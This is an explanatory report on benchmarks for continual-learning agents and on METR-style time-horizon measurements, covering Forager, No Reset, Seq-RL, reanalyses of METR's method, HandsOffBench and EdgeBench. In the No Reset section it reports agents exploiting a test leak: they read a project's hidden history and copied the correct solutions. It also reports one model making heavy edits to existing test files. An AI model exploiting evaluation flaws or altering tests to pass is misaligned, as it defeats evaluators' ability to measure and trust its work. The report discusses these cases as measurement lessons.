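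### Jelly Bean World, Forager and AgarCL

Researchers have built several simulated worlds for studying agents that never stop learning. In Jelly Bean World, an agent walks over an endless grid, collecting some items and avoiding others. It sees only the squares around it. The software generates new land as the agent explores, and the experimenter can change what the items are worth without telling the agent. This tests whether the agent can keep adapting in a world it can never fully see.

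The world's memory use grows with the area explored, so long runs become slow. Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) designed *Forager* to avoid this. Its grid is finite but wraps around at the edges, so the agent can walk in one direction forever, and the simulator runs at up to 100,000 frames per second with constant memory. The agent collects mushrooms that may regrow slowly, change in value or be poisonous. Experimenters can narrow the agent's field of view to test how much it relies on sight and how much it can remember. In one task, valuable mushrooms grew back slowly on the far side of a gap. DQN with a wide view went to check on them at the right times, but with a narrow view it rarely or never did.

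Another Forager task produced a clear case of lost plasticity. There were two patches of mushrooms, and every 250,000 steps the rewards changed so that the agent had to move to the other patch and prefer the other colour. PPO got steadily worse as the changes continued, while DQN declined only slightly. Tang and colleagues then stopped both agents' learning halfway through a ten-million-step run. Their scores fell because each could now collect mushrooms effectively only in the patch where it had stopped learning. Freezing an agent is an easy and useful check, because if its score doesn't change, it wasn't benefiting from continued learning at that point.

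Several published remedies for lost plasticity helped. The most reliable kept the network's weights close to their starting values, which stopped PPO's decline completely. Even so, PPO stayed well below a hand-written search program that knew where everything was and what it was worth. Giving the agents memory helped more. A version of PPO with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, came close to the search program. It still got worse when its weights were frozen, so it was learning as well as remembering. An agent with a declining curve may therefore have problems besides lost plasticity.

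In the hardest Forager task, a species of mushroom goes extinct after the agent has eaten 10,000 of them, and a new one with a different colour and value replaces it, so the agent's own success keeps changing the problem it faces. Every version of PPO tested stopped improving early and performed worse than the search programs.

AgarCL, introduced in *The Cell Must Go On* (2025), uses the online game Agar.io, in which each player is a cell that grows by eating pellets and smaller cells. When a larger cell eats the agent, the agent comes back at its original size, but nothing else resets. This tests adaptation among opponents, in a world whose behaviour changes as the agent grows. Its results are also much harder to interpret. Meinert and colleagues judge that the results so far mainly show that the game is difficult, and that an overall score can't be traced to any one ability. AgarCL's mini-games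 are better for finding out why an agent fails.

None of these worlds is much like a workplace. Forager has no physics, and its designers say it isn't realistic. It can be used to test how well an algorithm handles change, but not to estimate how long a particular robot would run before needing help.

### Tuning on the start of a run

Learning algorithms have many settings. Even DQN, one of the simpler algorithms, has more than 14, including the learning rate and how often it tries random actions. Researchers usually try many combinations over the full length of the experiment and report the best. In *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, Mesbahi, Panahi and colleagues (2024) object that an agent with only one lifetime can't run through it several hundred times beforehand to find the settings that suit it.

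Tuning an agent's settings on its whole lifetime leaks information about the future, even if the agent never sees a future observation. Suppose the office will move its shelf every 90 days. A researcher who tries 50 learning rates over three simulated years will end up with one that suits that schedule, even without knowing it. The robot then seems to adapt well to surprises, but its learning rate was chosen using them. This is much the same mistake as tuning a heating controller on the test buildings.

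The remedy is to tune on only the first k per cent of the run. If the run lasts n steps, the researcher tries every combination of settings for 0.01kn steps, picks the best, and then runs fresh agents with those settings fixed for all n steps.

Mesbahi and colleagues tuned DQN on the first 100,000 steps of two small tasks that last ten million steps. In one, the agent catches falling objects while two entries in its observation swap places every 10,000 steps. In the other, it balances a pole on a cart. On both tasks, the agents learned quickly and then their performance collapsed. Tuning on so few steps favoured settings that learn fast. On the catching task, for example, it led to a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning over the whole lifetime led to 0.0001. The collapse on the pole task is more worrying because that task never changes, so a change in the environment can't explain it.

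The same pattern appeared in Jelly Bean World when agents were tuned on the first 20% of a run in which rewards swapped every 150,000 steps. Methods for preserving plasticity often prevented the collapse, but which one worked depended on the task. Layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network within a steady range, did consistently well on the pole task but failed in Jelly Bean World. A researcher with access to the full run could have picked the right method for each task, and so would have missed how fragile the choice is.

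Choosing k takes judgement. Mesbahi and colleagues suggest a period long enough for the agent to become fairly good and meet some changes, but not all of them. A strict limit can also be unfair to a developer who has complete records from earlier installations, since tuning on those is legitimate. The tuning shouldn't use the later part of the run that the score describes. Tang and colleagues followed this rule in their Forager experiments on changing rewards, tuning on the first 10%.

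### Ten properties and no agent with all of them

Meinert and colleagues (October 2026) list ten desirable properties for an agent that learns throughout an uninterrupted life.

| Property | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| 1. Task-free, non-episodic online learning | Keep learning, with no resets and nobody announcing which task it faces or when the task changes |
| 2. Stability and plasticity | Keep useful abilities and remain able to learn |
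| 3. Bounded capacity | Stay within stated limits on storage, model size and computation |
| 4. Adaptive hierarchical computation | Spend little computation on easy problems and use higher levels of abstraction for hard ones |
| 5. Active sensing | Choose what to observe and in how much detail |
| 6. Memory and long-range credit | Recall facts after long gaps and connect late results with the actions that caused them |
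| 7. Learning without reward | Pick up knowledge and skills before any reward makes them useful |
| 8. World modelling | Predict what its possible actions would lead to, and revise those predictions |
| 9. Trade-offs | Weigh delays, conflicting goals and rare disasters |
| 10. Concurrent planning | Build plans from reusable parts and keep several going at once |

They know of no published evaluation that demonstrates all ten properties in a single agent. Studies have shown many of them separately, but under different conditions and often with resets or announced tasks. Two abilities that work separately may interfere when one agent needs both. For example, a robot might forget where the cups are when it learns a new floor plan.

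The finding is less striking than it sounds because Meinert and colleagues reviewed only a selection of the literature and judged it against a list they call opinionated. They acknowledge that having all ten properties on the list wouldn't prove that an agent learns continually, and that an agent might do so without some of them.

The fourth property is the easiest to dispute. It describes how an agent should work internally, and Meinert and colleagues call it a design hypothesis, conceding that neither inspecting a network nor timing its answers settles whether the agent has it. The fifth is doubtful as a general requirement, because many useful machines, such as heating controllers, have fixed sensors. Meinert and colleagues also admit that it does not fit neatly as either a fact about behaviour or a fact about the system's design. The eighth, ninth and tenth could count as one broad ability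 to reason and plan, so the total of ten depends partly on how the properties are divided. A robot that does one simple job for years may need neither the seventh nor the tenth.

Even the first is debatable. Resets that erase mistakes make a test easier, but people often announce new tasks in ordinary work, and it would be odd to disqualify an office assistant because its manager told it to start one. The second, third and sixth are much harder to do without. An agent that forgets its work, grows beyond its computer's capacity or can't learn from a mistake whose effects appear a week later will eventually need somebody to step in.

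Meinert and colleagues also propose a game that would test several of the properties together. In the game, a salty bean relieves hunger at once and causes thirst ten steps later, so a careful player picks up a hydrating bean first. People can already play it, but the proposal doesn't yet include results for any learning agent.

### Forty coding tasks in one session

Users of coding assistants and personal agents often give them one task after another in the same session, so the conversation grows and files from earlier tasks stay on the disk. Most benchmarks for language-model agents start every task afresh. Others, such as LifelongAgentBench, use sequences designed to test whether an agent learns from earlier tasks, so they can't show how well agents do ordinary tasks when nobody clears the session. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, removed the resets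 between tasks in two existing benchmarks and left the tasks and their grading unchanged.

The first, GAIA2, tests personal assistants on a simulated smartphone with email, messages, a calendar and contacts. Its Search tasks involve finding information and its Execution tasks involve making changes. An agent did up to 20 tasks in a row. The team ordered them so that doing one correctly never made a later one impossible, which meant leaving out 65 of the 160 Execution tasks. Mistakes carried over, so if an agent deleted the wrong contact, that contact was gone for the rest of the session.

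In the second benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, agents fix real problems in software projects. An agent did up to 40 tasks from the same project. The team still reset the project's code to the correct version before each task, because the tests require it. Only the conversation and the agent's own files carried over, so this half of the study doesn't test whether an agent can cope with bad code it wrote in earlier tasks.

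Each agent attempted every GAIA2 task five times and every SWE-Bench Pro task three times, both separately and in sequence. The table shows the average success rate and pass^k, the share of tasks solved in every run.

| Model and tasks | Average, separate | Average, in sequence | Every run, separate | Every run, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Search | 87.6% | 86.2% | 70.0% | 68.8% |
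| Opus 4.6, Execution | 83.2% | 80.2% | 67.4% | 61.1% |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-Bench Pro | 51.0% | 50.2% | 44.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4, Search | 90.2% | 92.1% | 76.2% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.4, Execution | 70.9% | 68.2% | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-Bench Pro | 53.8% | 53.6% | 44.5% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, Search | 81.3% | 76.0% | 58.8% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro, Execution | 70.1% | 63.8% | 38.9% | 30.5% |
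| DeepSeek v4 Pro, SWE-Bench Pro | 50.4% | 44.3% | 41.2% | 30.5% |

On average, Opus 4.6 lost 1.7 percentage points, GPT-5.4 lost 0.3, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9. The three had scored within four points of each other on SWE-Bench Pro when they did the tasks separately, so the usual score did not predict DeepSeek's larger loss. DeepSeek's loss on Execution is within the margin of error, but its losses on the other two sets are not.

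The share of tasks solved in every run fell in eight of the nine cases, including some where the average hardly moved. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro fell by 0.2 points, but the share of tasks it solved in every run fell by 7.6 points. The share solved at least once barely changed, so nearly all the tasks remained solvable, but the agents solved them less consistently. That makes sense, because each run of a sequence builds up its own history, so the same task starts from a different situation each time. Froger and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures, so the general pattern deserves more trust than the size of any one drop.

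In a long session, all three models also wrote 20% to 60% less text per task. On SWE-Bench Pro, they opened about a quarter to a third fewer files, presumably because they had already seen much of the project. Opus and GPT-5.4 did this without losing accuracy. DeepSeek made broad changes early and edited existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 when it did the tasks separately.

On GAIA2, the agents wrote small programs to handle their data and kept them for later tasks. One program fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The agent reused it in later tasks with the same limit, whether or not the phone held more contacts. A reset would have deleted the faulty program along with everything else. Among 1,574 runs with programs of this kind, those with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those that checked whether they had fetched everything. The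 comparison doesn't control for the model or the task, so the fixed limit may not account for the whole difference.

Giving the agents a larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, did not reduce their losses. When a session outgrows the window, the harness replaces older parts with a summary, which might have explained the lower scores. To test this, the team repeated the SWE-Bench Pro sequences with a window of a million tokens instead of 200,000, enough to keep nearly everything. All three models did worse. The drop from separate tasks was now 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus and 15.1 for DeepSeek. On GAIA2, a very small window of 32,000 tokens lowered scores even on separate tasks. Because window size can affect scores greatly, evaluators should report it.

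Long sessions can also expose faults in the test itself. In a pilot run that the team excluded, a mistake had left the projects' hidden history readable. Agents that worked through the tasks in sequence found the correct solutions there and solved every task from the third onward. Agents that were reset between tasks never exploited the mistake, because each reset erased what they had found. Evaluators should read the record of what agents did in long sessions, especially if scores suddenly improve.

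### Training without resets

Froger and colleagues also asked whether training could make an agent better at long sessions. They used Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model that solved 45.8% of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks separately but only 25.6% in sequence. They trained one copy with ordinary reinforcement learning on separate GAIA2-style tasks. Another copy trained on the same tasks with a method they call Seq-RL. It began each session with about 100,000 tokens of earlier work already in place, mistakes included, and then did six tasks in a row. The reward for each task also depended a little on the later ones:

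Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 × (average of r over the later tasks in the session)

Here rᵢ is the agent's reward for task i alone. The second term gives the agent a reason to leave its files and notes in a useful state.

The model had little left to learn from separate tasks, and its average reward rose only from 0.537 to 0.555. The same tasks were much harder when earlier work was left in place, and the reward rose from 0.232 to 0.443. The table shows how this affected performance on software tasks, which neither copy had practised in this training.

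| Training | SWE-Bench Pro, separate | SWE-Bench Pro, in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 45.8% | 25.6% |
| Separate tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Separate tasks, each after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Seq-RL | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Ordinary training did not improve performance in long sessions, while Seq-RL recovered most of the lost performance. The agent also resumed checking its work, spending 2.7 turns per task on running tests, up from 1.1. The gains were much smaller on GAIA2, where the model's performance had dropped less.

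The third row suggests that most of the improvement came from practising with a long history. Doing six tasks in a row added less than a point, well within the margin of error, although the agent then needed 21% to 41% less text to get the same results. The extra reward for helping later tasks may also have contributed, but the evidence for that is weak too. Seq-RL used about 25,000 GPU hours, compared with 15,000 for ordinary training, and the team tried it on only one model.

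## Measuring how long a task an agent can complete

In Froger and colleagues' sessions, an agent that failed one task could still pass the next, because the tasks were separate. But in a single long task, later steps depend on earlier ones, so one mistake can spoil hours of good work.

### Compounding error

The cup robot that succeeded in 99% of its fetches had about a 37% chance of completing 100 in a row. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has the same chance of finishing a 100-step task if a single failure ruins it. At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to about 90%, and the length of task the agent has an even chance of finishing rises from 69 steps to 693.

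A test of single steps would barely distinguish these two agents. Over 200 separate steps, the first would make about two mistakes and the second would most likely make none, so they would score about 99% and 100%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, makes a similar point about language-model agents, which often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge for a single step.

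In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord used this idea to model METR's results. He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. The success rate then halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, as in radioactive decay:

success rate = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life. With a half-life of 120 minutes, an agent completes 71% of one-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. For an 80% success rate, tasks can be no longer than about 39 minutes. For 99%, the limit is under two minutes.

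The model underestimates how often an agent succeeds if the agent can recover from its errors. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten of them. Only 0.1% of its steps then do lasting damage, so it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks instead of 37%. How much an agent can recover depends on the task as well as the agent. A coding agent can undo a bad edit when a test fails, but an agent that sends an email to the wrong person can't take it back.

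Differences between tasks cause another problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports how GPT-5 did on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the length at which it succeeded half the time. The agent solved about a third of these tasks in every run and another third in none, and was inconsistent only on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of solving each task, six runs of the same task would all have ended the same way only about 3% of the time.

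*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, were all successes or all failures. The figure would have been about 60% if runs were independent and their chance of success depended only on the length of the task.

This matters to anyone who plans to let an agent retry tasks. If an agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. With GPT-5's pattern, and a 50% success rate on the inconsistent third of tasks, that figure falls to 62.5%, because retrying doesn't help with the tasks it never solves. But the chance of succeeding on all three attempts rises from 12.5% to 37.5%. A user can often find out by trial which tasks the agent reliably completes.

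Differences between tasks also change how fast success falls with length. Suppose an agent has a half-life of eight hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. It completes about 45% of two-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Fitting a single half-life to the two-hour result would give a success rate of only 4% on the eight-hour tasks.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

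METR uses a more flexible curve than Ord's. It defines an agent's time horizon as the task length, in human working time, at which the curve predicts that the agent will succeed at a given rate.

METR first times contractors on the tasks. They have an average of about five years' experience in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempt each task. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which reduces the influence of one very slow person. For example, if three people take 60, 90 and 240 minutes, the ordinary average is 130 minutes and the geometric mean is 109. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used an expert's estimate.

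METR then uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness for the model, and runs the agent six times on every task in a larger test set. Software scores each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating and correct the scores. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve to the results. It can be written as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t)

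where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The 50% horizon is h, since the odds are even when t equals h. The slope b sets how quickly the odds improve as tasks get shorter. METR finds the values of h and b that best fit each agent's results, giving less weight to individual tasks that belong to a large family of similar ones.

Suppose the fit gives a 50% horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing that by 0.6 gives about 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is 120 minutes halved 2.3 times, or about 24 minutes.

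The table compares this curve with Ord's model for an agent with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | METR's curve, slope 0.6 | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% | 92% |
| 30 minutes | 77% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 65% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 23% | 6% |

METR's curve falls more gradually, as you would expect if some long tasks suit the agent and some short ones don't. The choice of curve matters most to people who need high reliability. On METR's curve, this agent's 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because estimating them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

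The 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon. METR (2026) explains that this curve has only two adjustable parameters and must fit both ends of the data, so an improvement on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon. An improvement on easy tasks can also lower the 50% horizon. In a later note on its modelling choices, METR changed the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that every run on a task shorter than 15 minutes counted as a success. Although this change could only improve the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The original curve was shallow because it had to fit a few failures on very easy tasks.

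### Task difficulty and running time

A 12-hour horizon means that an agent has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person 12 hours. People often misread it as meaning that the agent can work alone for 12 hours. METR says that when agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. They often write code in one go and need to look up less.

A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent can keep doing a series of small jobs. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Debugging a complicated system can be a long task in METR's sense, because each repair uncovers a new problem that makes sense only to somebody who remembers the earlier ones. The cup robot ran for 20 hours between rescues, but its time horizon was far shorter than that, because each fetch might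 take a person a minute.

The people METR times come to each task with little background. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours, and somebody who already knows the project might need much less time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they have clear instructions and can be scored automatically. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

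### Sixteen hours and above

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. No task was longer than about 30 hours.

The published horizons grew quickly, and so did the uncertainty.

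| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

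The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and many of their lengths are guesses. The suite needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than a model's 50% horizon to estimate it well. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, its curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data, and the crossing point depends on a handful of results.

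A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated horizon. METR recalculated the horizons without the suite's public tasks, which make up about 15% of it. Most changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. It had done particularly well on a few public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate.

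The longest tasks are also the ones whose length METR is most likely to have overestimated, because the largest noisy estimates will include many that are too high. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of a task's true length. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it noted on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task suite.

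### The November 2026 update

On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which addressed the lack of long tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says the new tasks take people far longer than those in the original suite, and that some are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. Models did less well on the new tasks that call for judgement.

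The new estimate is that the horizon doubles about every 110 days, which means it grows about tenfold in a year. METR's original estimate was a doubling about every seven months since 2019, or slightly more than threefold growth per year. Growth already looked faster in *Time Horizon 1.1*, which estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new estimate is between these two.

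The working-week figure is much less certain than it sounds, because most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If they are about as accurate as the old ones, a task that METR puts at 40 hours could easily take a person 10 hours or 160. Averaging over many tasks cancels some of these errors, but not a tendency to guess consistently too high or too low. The update solves the shortage of long tasks, but too few people have been timed completing them.

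Faisal also describes how Ramez Naam, a writer and investor, tried to compare METR's chart with internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. At an 80% success rate, Naam estimated the horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. A gap in this direction is unsurprising given METR's own warnings about clean, well-defined tasks.

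### Two reanalyses

Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. They fitted a more flexible curve, and it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person 25 minutes was hardly more difficult for an AI system than one that takes 3 minutes. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with task length.

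Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. When Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on task families left out of the fitting, their predictions beat the standard method on all 12 accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these, the new estimate fell outside METR's 95% confidence interval.

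The exponential trend still holds, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute it. METR calculates each horizon without using the model's release date, so the method doesn't build the growth into the results. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these scores were almost identical to METR's horizons. Their main warning is that nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for tasks longer than 30 hours. If it levels off again there, a small improvement could make the horizon rise sharply.

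They assume that the tasks resemble real work, which many other critics dispute. They also note that the method can fail outside software. When METR tried it on questions about videos, the time people needed did not predict well whether an AI system would succeed. Anyone who wants a time horizon for another field, such as legal work, should first check that longer tasks are harder for agents.

The second reanalysis looked at the human times, which METR treats as exactly known, although some rest on one or two people and others on a guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, carried that uncertainty through to the horizons, which widened their confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Leaving these people out makes a task look shorter than it is, because someone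 who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the horizons are wrong by that factor too, so the ratio between one year's horizon and the next year's stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change that ratio. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished sooner. That would make the hardest tasks look too short and the growth look slower than it was.

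The table puts these results beside METR's own checks.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A different selection of tasks | Often up to a factor of 2 either way | METR |
| A different curve | Down by up to 35% | METR |
| No task counted as longer than 8 hours | Down by 10% to 15% | METR |
| Correction for noise in the human times | Down by about 30%, but possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% | METR |
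| Failed human attempts counted | Up by 28% to 47% | ErnestScribbler |
| All human times off by the typical difference between people | Up or down by a factor of 2.3 | ErnestScribbler |

The fourth and fifth rows would shift the published figures in opposite directions by similar amounts, so there is no obvious correction to make. A horizon of 12 hours is best read as somewhere between a morning's work and several days' work.

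The doubling time is more robust, but it still depends on the tasks. When METR moved to *Time Horizon 1.1*, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Both changes make growth look faster, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The November suite changed the tasks again, so any difference between its doubling time and an earlier one may be partly due to the tasks rather than the models.

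### Whole projects

A time horizon is measured on self-contained tasks. A benchmark can instead give the agent a whole project with many parts that depend on each other, and then test the agent on some of those parts separately. The difference between the two scores measures how much worse the agent does when it has to do everything in one go.

*HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) takes this approach with 32 everyday projects collected from people of various backgrounds. The agent works in a simulated world with 70 web applications and 194 services that keep a record of what it has done. Later parts of a project use decisions, figures and files from earlier parts, so an agent that miscalculates a budget might go on to book a venue that costs too much. A project can take thousands of steps, and software checks the results against an average of 195 criteria.

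The best model fully completed 31.5% of the subtasks with a minimal harness and 38.5% with a more capable one. No combination of model and harness completed a whole project, but this adds little to the subtask results because compounding error alone would nearly guarantee it. If a project had only five subtasks and an agent had a 38.5% chance of completing each, it would finish the project less than 1% of the time, so it would most likely complete none of the 32 projects.

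The comparison with isolated subtasks is more useful. Chua gave agents some of the subtasks alone, scored them by the same criteria, and found that the agents did substantially better than they did within a complete project. The drop could come from earlier mistakes, such as a wrong budget, or from the length of the session, which can distract an agent even if everything so far is correct. An evaluator could separate the two by starting the agent halfway through a project, with the right files and a long but correct history. If the agent still does badly, its own earlier mistakes aren't the cause.

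Froger and colleagues' agents lost much less performance in long sessions, but their tasks didn't depend on each other. A test like HandsOffBench is therefore a better guide for someone who wants an agent to run an entire project.

OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, is another benchmark of long tasks, in which agents operate a computer through workflows that last several hours. *DeliverBench* (2026), which tests professional projects with several stages, lists it among the related benchmarks. An agent may fail these tasks because it loses track of a long job or because it misreads the screen. As with Vysotskyi and colleagues' professional web applications, evaluators need to compare a low score with results from short tasks on the same screens before attributing it to task length.

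### Twelve hours of improvement

Some long tasks, such as speeding up a scheduling program or fitting a scientific model to data, have no clear point of success because the result can always be a little better. For these tasks, an evaluator can record how the agent's score rises as it keeps working.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) tests agents on 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Experts spent an average of 57 hours on each task. Agents get at least 12 hours and can submit their work at any point to a separate program, which scores it against hidden criteria and returns feedback. The benchmark excludes tasks that are mainly about reading a screen, so that poor visual perception is not mistaken for poor learning.

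The developers gave five models three runs on each task and recorded the best score so far. The table shows the averages, out of 100.

| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 |

All the models made most of their progress early. Opus 4.8 reached 39.0 in the first two hours and gained only 3.2 points in the last six. The ranking stayed the same, but GLM-5.1 halved its distance from GPT-5.4 between the second hour and the twelfth.

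The developers describe these averages with a curve called a log-sigmoid:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time the agent has been working, S_max is the score it would eventually approach, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of S_max, and β sets how sharply the score rises. If S_max is 100, t_mid is two hours and β is 1, the score is 50 after two hours, 67 after four and 86 after twelve. METR's curve has the same mathematical form, but it falls as tasks take humans longer, while this one rises with the agent's working time.

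The curve accounted for at least 99.7% of the variation in each model's 12-hour average. It fitted nearly as well over 28 hours on 80 tasks and over 72 hours on 18 tasks, though the longest test included only two models. When the developers fitted the curve to the first six and a half hours, it predicted the rest of the 12-hour average to within about a point.

This close a fit is not very surprising, because the best score so far can never go down and averaging hundreds of rising lines almost always gives a smooth one. Three other S-shaped curves fitted about as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. A straight line on a logarithmic time scale was clearly worse, at 0.72. The data therefore support an S-shape that levels off, but hardly favour the log-sigmoid over the other S-shaped curves.

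To explain the log-sigmoid law, the developers picture a task as a network of small achievements, each of which makes its neighbours easier to reach. Progress is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, and slow at the end because little is left to achieve. If x is the share achieved so far, the rate of progress is then proportional to x(1 − x). They must also assume that each further level of difficulty multiplies the searching needed to get the log-sigmoid. They acknowledge that the law can fail when tasks have bottlenecks or when agents reach the halfway point at very different times.

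The curve gives very little information about a single task. Suppose each of 100 tasks scores 0 until the agent solves it and 100 afterwards, and the agent has solved 50 of them after two hours, 67 after four and 86 after twelve. The average score then matches the example curve above exactly. After four hours it is 67, but no task has a score of 67, and the curve doesn't show whether the agent will solve a particular unsolved task in the next hour.

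Progress on real tasks in EdgeBench was less extreme but still uneven. A GPT-5.5 agent reconstructing a published analysis of gravitational waves submitted 224 attempts in 12 hours, and only 27 of them raised its best score by at least a tenth of a point. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0, with the largest jump between the fourth and fifth hours, after feedback showed which part of the analysis was weakest. The developers found that the curve's error shrank steadily as they averaged over more tasks. A company that runs agents on hundreds of jobs could therefore use such a curve to decide how many hours to pay for, but the curve can't guide that decision for a single job.

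The gravitational-wave agent also had help that many real jobs don't provide. A hidden judge scored its work on request and broke the score down by component. Without the judge, the agent might have kept working on parts that were already good enough. Models that assume a constant failure rate fit this kind of work badly, because the agent improved even though nearly nine out of ten submissions achieved almost nothing.

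An agent's best score can rise without any learning, because more attempts give it more chances to get lucky. To test for learning, the developers gave Opus 4.8 one continuous 12-hour run on each of 17 tasks and compared it with the best of six fresh two-hour runs. The continuous run averaged 43.0 and the best of the fresh runs averaged 36.1, so keeping the agent's files and notes raised the average by about seven points.

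They also measured learning speed, defined as how much models improved over two hours on 18 tasks where their first attempts had scored about the same. It had doubled roughly every three months since September 2025. This is close to the doubling time of METR's horizon, but a model could learn faster during a task without being able to complete longer ones.

A larger context window also helped. With a window of a million tokens rather than 200,000, Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher on 42 tasks after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Froger and colleagues, however, had found that all three of their models did worse with the larger window. They used different models, but the content of the history may also explain the difference in results. In EdgeBench, the agent's whole history concerns its current task, whereas most of the history in a 40-task session concerns tasks the agent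 has already finished.

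## Deciding how many runs are needed

METR runs each agent six times on every task, and EdgeBench gave each model three runs. Whether these numbers are enough depends on what the evaluator wants to claim and how much the results vary between runs.

### Four causes of variation

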